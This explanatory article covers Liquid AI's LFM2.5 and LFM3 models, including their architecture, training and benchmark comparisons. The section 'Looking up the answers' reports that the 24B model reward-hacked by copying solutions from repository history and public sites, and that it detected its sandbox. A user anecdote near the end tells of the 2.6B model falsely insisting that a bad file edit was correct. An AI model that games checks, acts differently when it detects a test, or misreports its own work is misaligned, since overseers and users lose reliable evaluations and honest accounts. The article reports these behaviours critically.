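| LFM2.5-24B-A2B | October 2026 | 24 billion, 2.45 billion active | 33 trillion | 131,072 | Multi-step agents on laptops and desktops |

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for any one token. The three larger models always write a reasoning trace before they answer.

### The smallest models

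Liquid AI recommends the 350M model for extracting data and calling tools, and advises against using it for mathematics, code or creative writing. *LFM2.5-350M* reports that the model's IFBench score rose from LFM2-350M's 18.20 to 40.69 after 18 trillion more tokens of pretraining and large-scale reinforcement learning. Its MMLU-Pro score rose only from 19.29 to 20.01. Liquid AI says the model outperforms others more than twice its size in knowledge, but Qwen3.5-0.8B scores 37.42 on MMLU-Pro in the announcement's table.

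Liquid AI trained the 230M model partly by distillation from the 350M model, which it nearly matches on BFCLv3 (43.26 against 44.11). It does much worse than the 350M model on tasks that take a whole conversation, with a success rate of 5.26% against 18.86% on the telecom part of τ²-bench. Its appeal is its speed, which is 213 tokens per second on the Galaxy S25 Ultra and 42 on a Raspberry Pi 5.

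Liquid AI also ran a fine-tuned version on the onboard computer of a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. When told to walk forward three metres and then kneel, for example, the model wrote a sequence of tool calls, each of which started a movement skill that NVIDIA had already trained. The language model chose the skills and their settings but didn't control the joints.

### Learning to decline

The January models tended to guess when they lacked the facts to answer a question. To address this in the 8B-A1B model, Liquid AI added a stage of reinforcement learning with a reward based on avg@k, the average result of several attempts at the same question. This was meant to train the model to decline questions it can't answer reliably.

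| AA-Omniscience | LFM2-8B-A1B | LFM2.5-8B-A1B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 7.3% | 8.7% |
| Wrong answers (calculated) | 85.8% | 33.4% |
| Declined (calculated) | 6.9% | 58.0% |
| Score | −78.4 | −24.7 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from declining to answer more often, since the model has little more knowledge than its predecessor. Qwen3.5-4B gets about twice as many questions right (17.2%) but scores −51.5 because it rarely declines. The 24B-A2B model has three times as many parameters as the 8B one but scores −24.9, so greater size didn't improve the result either.

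The 8B model improved unevenly as an agent. Its success rate on τ²-bench rose from 13.6% to 88.1% on telecom tasks and from 7.0% to 39.8% on retail tasks. Qwen3.5-4B matches it on telecom and reaches 71.9% on retail.

### How mixture of experts works

Both models with an "A" in their names use a mixture of experts (MoE). An ordinary LFM2.5 layer has one feed-forward network, which processes every token. An MoE layer has many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. LFM2.5-24B-A2B has 40 layers, with 64 experts in each MoE layer, of which four run:

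```
scores = Router(x)                       one score for each of the 64 experts
output = w1·E1(x) + w2·E2(x) + w3·E3(x) + w4·E4(x)
```

Here x is the token's vector, E1 to E4 are the four experts with the highest scores, and the weights w come from those scores. Suppose the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and, at one position in the vector, the four experts produce 5, 2, 1 and 0. The layer's output there is 2.0 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0 = 2.8. The layer does not run the other 60 experts for this token, but the router chooses again at the next layer and for the next token.

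In its post on the release, PyTorchKR (2026) puts the active parameters at 2.45 billion, which is enough to estimate how the 24 billion divide up:

```
shared + experts           = 24 billion
shared + experts × 4/64    = 2.45 billion

experts = (24 − 2.45) / (60/64) = 23 billion
shared  = 24 − 23               =  1 billion
```

Every token uses the shared billion, which includes the convolutions, attention and the token table, plus about 1.4 billion parameters' worth of experts.

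The device still has to keep all 24 billion in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. With 4-bit quantization (Q4_K_M) and a 4,000-token prompt, the model takes 15 GB. To generate a token, though, the processor reads only about a tenth of the parameters, or 1.5 GB, so the model writes about as fast as a much smaller one:

| Model | Memory | Decode, Apple M5 Max | Decode, AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 |
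|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | Under 2.5 GB | 220 tokens/s | 113 tokens/s |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | Under 6 GB | 253 tokens/s | 146 tokens/s |
| LFM2.5-24B-A2B | 15 GB | 184 tokens/s | 114 tokens/s |

On the AMD chip, the 24B model is as fast as the 2.6B one, even though it has nine times as many parameters. This speed is also why Liquid AI made both MoE models reason before every answer, since each reasoning token takes relatively little time to generate.

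Prefill benefits mainly from needing little arithmetic per token, because a batch of prompt tokens uses many different experts. If the router chose at random, 32 tokens would use 87% of the experts in a layer, so the processor would still have to read most of the model.

For server use, Liquid AI reports up to 21,000 output tokens per second on one Nvidia B300 graphics processor. According to PyTorchKR, the model is faster than its rivals on that processor with 32 or more simultaneous requests, but slower than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with 16 or fewer.

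### What "on-device" means at 24 billion parameters

In January, a phone with 719 MB of free memory could run an LFM2.5 model. LFM2.5-24B-A2B requires a well-equipped laptop or desktop. It needs 15 GB, which is more memory than most phones have in total and would leave almost nothing for other programs on a 16 GB laptop. LM Studio, a program for running models locally, describes the predecessor, LFM2-24B-A2B, as fitting in 32 GB.

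Long inputs add to the memory required. The predecessor has ten attention layers, and Liquid AI kept the same layer design. If those layers have the same dimensions as in the 1.2B model, the KV cache for a full context would take another 2.7 GB.

The model needs at least six times as much memory as LFM2.5-2.6B, but the "A2B" in its name can mislead people about this. For example, *Liquid AI 發表 LFM2.5 開源模型 助企業建構在地 AI 工作流程* (何, 2026) incorrectly states that it needs less memory than an ordinary model with 2 billion parameters.

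For a phone, the choice is between the 2.6B and 8B models. Liquid AI reports that both generate about 30 tokens per second on a phone, so a 1,000-token reasoning trace takes over half a minute.

### Training inside agent programs

Liquid AI trained the 24B model by continuing an earlier run. When the model's predecessor came out in February, Liquid AI said in *LFM2-24B-A2B* that pretraining had reached 17 trillion tokens and was still under way, and that an LFM2.5 version would follow. After pretraining, Liquid AI mid-trained the model in two phases, first on 2 trillion tokens of better text with a context of 32,000 tokens, then on 300 billion tokens of mostly long documents with a context of 131,000. Both phases included tool calls and multi-turn conversations.

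Post-training had five stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning.
2. Training separate specialist versions of the model, called teachers.
3. Distilling the teachers' ordinary skills into one model.
4. Distilling their agent skills into it.
5. Reinforcement learning inside agent programs.

Liquid AI described these methods in more detail for the 2.6B model, where it applied them in four stages because there was a single round of distillation. The teacher models covered instruction following, mathematics, knowledge, code, tool use and long contexts. Each started from the same fine-tuned model and was trained further in its own area, first with more fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning.

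In January, Liquid AI combined the Thinking model's specialist branches by merging their parameters, but it now uses on-policy distillation. The student model writes its own response to a prompt, and the teacher for that subject gives feedback on every token. In ordinary distillation, the student learns from text that another model or a person wrote, so it never sees how to recover from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning uses the student's own attempts, but an attempt of 2,000 tokens may get only one score, which gives little indication of where it went wrong. Liquid AI says training stays stable because the teachers and student share a starting point, so the teachers' suggestions are never far from what the student might have written.

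The last stage uses harnesses, programs that turn a language model into an agent by giving it instructions and tools, carrying out its tool calls and returning the results. For each attempt, Liquid AI picks a task and a harness at random and starts them in a sandbox isolated from other systems. The tasks include research, writing, programming, data analysis and managing documents. The reward combines a language model's judgement against a rubric, checks by a program and a "hard safety gate", which Liquid AI doesn't define. A proxy between the model and the harness records every token, so the company can train with harnesses such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent without changing them.

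This should reduce the formatting failures common in small models, because the model trains with the same tools and instructions that users will give it. It may help less in a harness that wasn't part of the training.

### Looking up the answers

While Liquid AI was training the 24B model's teachers, the model sometimes looked up answers instead of working them out. It searched the history of a code repository, where a later version may already contain the solution, and public sites such as GitHub, PyPI and Hugging Face. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the task was meant to teach. A program that only checks whether the final code works can't detect that a solution was copied.

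The model also detected that it was in a sandbox, which Liquid AI found more surprising. The company says the behaviour "looks emergent" but that the training data may have contained similar patterns. It responded by tightening the sandboxes, and says all its published results come from sealed environments.

Sealing the tests makes the benchmark scores more trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the model stopped looking for shortcuts. Liquid AI gives examples of shortcuts but doesn't say how often they occurred, or whether it retrained the affected teachers before distilling them into the final model. An agent on a user's laptop usually has internet access, and looking up an existing solution is often the right choice. It is a problem when the user needs original work, or when the agent satisfies an automatic check without fixing the fault.

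Recognising a sandbox matters because developers test agents in sandboxes before giving them access to real files and accounts. The results are less informative if the model behaves differently when it can tell it is in one. Liquid AI doesn't report any such change in behaviour.

### Results against Qwen3.6

Liquid AI's main comparison is with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another MoE model:

| Benchmark | Task | LFM2.5-24B-A2B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
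|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Long tasks in business apps | 27.69 | 8.72 |
| LiveClaw | Multi-step agent tasks | 48.09 | 38.19 |
| ToolSandbox | Tool use | 80.71 | 75.02 |
| BFCLv4 | Tool use | 65.01 | 65.00 |
| τ³-bench Banking | Customer service | 8.04 | 7.63 |
| PinchBench | Agent tasks | 83.18 | 89.93 |
| WebArena Verified | Tasks on websites | 26.75 | 37.62 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 74.69 | 64.21 |
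| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 74.42 | 83.69 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 51.00 | 66.20 |

Liquid AI says its model leads or matches competing models on five of the eight agent and tool-use tests. It clearly leads Qwen on three of those five. On BFCLv4 the two models differ by only 0.01 points, and both fail over 90% of the banking tasks. LFM2.5 scores three times as high as Qwen on AutomationBench but still fails most of the time.

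The model trails in science and programming by margins as large as most of its leads. It trailed by 15 points on SWE-Bench Verified, even though Liquid AI ran the test in OpenCode, one of the harnesses used in training. Liquid AI recommends adding search or document retrieval for work that needs a lot of knowledge.

Liquid AI also says that Qwen3.6 has about 50% more total and active parameters. That is right for total parameters. It is also right for active parameters if we use the rounded figures in the model names, which are 3 billion for Qwen3.6 and 2 billion for Liquid AI's model. But the more exact figure for Liquid AI's model is 2.45 billion, which makes the difference 22%.

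### What LFM3 changed

For LFM3, Liquid AI repeated its architecture search with long agent sessions in mind. The new search used 14 combinations of device and software, including graphics processors, a Raspberry Pi, cloud CPUs and a Qualcomm NPU, whereas the earlier one used only two CPUs.

| | LFM2.5-1.2B | LFM2.5-2.6B | LFM3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 16 | 30 | 24 |
| Gated short convolutions | 10 | 22 | 13 |
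| Sliding-window attention | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Full attention | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Convolution kernel | 3 tokens | 3 tokens | 7 tokens |
| Context | 32,768 | 131,072 | About 256,000 |

Both changes let information travel further without full attention. The ten convolutions in LFM2.5-1.2B can carry it at most 20 tokens. LFM3 has 13 convolutions with a kernel of 7, which reaches six tokens back, so they can carry it 78 tokens. Each of its five sliding-window layers covers 256 tokens, the current one and the 255 before it, so together they can carry it another 1,275. A detail from the previous paragraph can now reach the next word without passing through a full-attention layer.

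The five sliding-window layers add little to the cache because each keeps only the last 256 tokens. With 8,000 tokens in context, they would together store about 3% as much as the six full-attention layers, if all the layers have the same dimensions.

Liquid AI made three smaller changes. Each attention head now has a gate that can turn its output down to zero. The full-attention layers rotate only half of each query and key by position, so the other half can match on content at any distance. Each block rescales its output as well as its input.

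Liquid AI says LFM3-1.7B is as fast per parameter as LFM2-1.2B on short prompts and about 25% faster per parameter with 8,000 tokens in context. Because it has about 45% more parameters, its actual speed would be roughly 30% lower on short prompts and 14% lower at 8,000 tokens.

The first release has six models, all built on LFM3-1.7B-Base. Four handle text, vision, audio and combined ("omni") input, and two "decision" models are specialised versions of the vision and omni models. January's vision and audio models also shared a backbone, the 1.2B Base model. According to Liquid AI's *LFM3-1.7B-GGUF*, the licence hasn't changed, so the $10 million revenue limit still applies.

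### Was the old design minimal?

The *LFM2 Technical Report* says the original search "selects a minimal hybrid architecture" of short convolutions and grouped-query attention. Liquid AI considered and rejected sliding-window attention in that search, but when it tried replacing some convolutions in LFM3, sliding-window attention gave the best balance of quality and speed. The earlier result therefore depended on the conditions of the search. The hardware had since changed, and Liquid AI now also wanted more ability per parameter and faster handling of long contexts.

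Part of the original claim has held up. Short convolutions still make up more than half of LFM3's layers, and it again has no state-space or linear-attention layers. But Liquid AI doesn't name the other layers it tried or give their scores, so the new search has the same gap in its evidence as the old one.

### LFM3-1.7B against LFM2.5-2.6B

LFM3-1.7B has about 35% fewer parameters than LFM2.5-2.6B and had about 35% less pretraining text, 22 trillion tokens instead of 34 trillion. It still does better on nearly everything Liquid AI measured:

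| Benchmark | LFM3-1.7B | LFM2.5-2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| LiveClaw | 45.60 | 14.70 |
| AutomationBench (public) | 41.29 | 0.94 |
| BFCLv4 | 71.39 | 55.89 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 43.40 | 18.00 |
| IFBench | 73.03 | 60.48 |
| GPQA Diamond | 63.37 | 57.78 |
| AA-Omniscience, right answers | 7.07 | 8.75 |
| AA-Omniscience, wrong answers (calculated) | 6.6 | 42.3 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 52.83 | 6.00 |
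| RULER, 128,000 tokens | 65.56 | 1.15 |

LFM3's gains can't all be credited to its architecture, because its training changed too. Its pretraining text had more code, scientific papers and mathematics, and its supervised fine-tuning alone used 1.75 trillion tokens. One post-training stage also runs reinforcement learning in many subjects at once, an approach Liquid AI had argued against in January. No one has published a comparison of the two architectures trained on the same data.

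The last two rows of the table show a serious weakness in LFM2.5-2.6B. It accepts 131,072 tokens, and Liquid AI recommends it for "long-context workflows", but it can do almost nothing with an input of nearly that length on RULER, which tests whether a model can find and use information in a long text. In a comment under the Hugging Face article about the model, one user wrote that it started well but got much worse later in the context. It overwrote a file and kept claiming that the edit was correct, even after reading the file again. Another user saw it present badly formatted data from a tool as fact, which Gemma 4 E4B didn't do in a similar test. These are only anecdotes, but Liquid AI's scores support the first complaint.

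The October table also weakens a claim from August, when Liquid AI said the 2.6B model led on every instruction-following benchmark. Some of the scores for its rivals have changed a great deal since then:

| Benchmark | LFM2.5-2.6B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 59.17 → 60.48 | 48.40 → 38.16 | 56.47 → 48.84 |
| Multi-IF | 80.07 → 84.80 | 55.67 → 80.32 | 62.55 → 84.44 |
| IFStruct | 85.49 → 82.18 | 36.25 → 87.05 | 78.50 → 89.20 |

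With the new scores, LFM2.5-2.6B leads clearly on IFBench and barely on Multi-IF, but trails both Qwen models on IFStruct, Liquid AI's own test. A jump from 36 to 87 for the same model must come mostly from how the company ran or scored the test.

LFM3-1.7B also makes the 24B model hard to justify for some uses. It scores higher on AutomationBench (41.29 vs. 27.69), WebArena Verified (38.42 vs. 26.75) and BFCLv4, though it has a fourteenth of the parameters and needs about 1 GB of memory instead of 15. The larger model scores higher on GPQA Diamond (74.42 vs. 63.37) and SWE-Bench Verified (51.00 vs. 43.40). Liquid AI published these scores in separate tables with no model in common, so the test settings and the AutomationBench versions may differ.

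As of early December 2026, no outside benchmark results are known for LFM2.5-24B-A2B or LFM3-1.7B. In the only independent check of the 24B model, PyTorchKR found that its larger vocabulary encoded Korean Wikipedia articles in 16.7% fewer tokens than its predecessor's, close to the reduction implied by Liquid AI's own figures for Korean.
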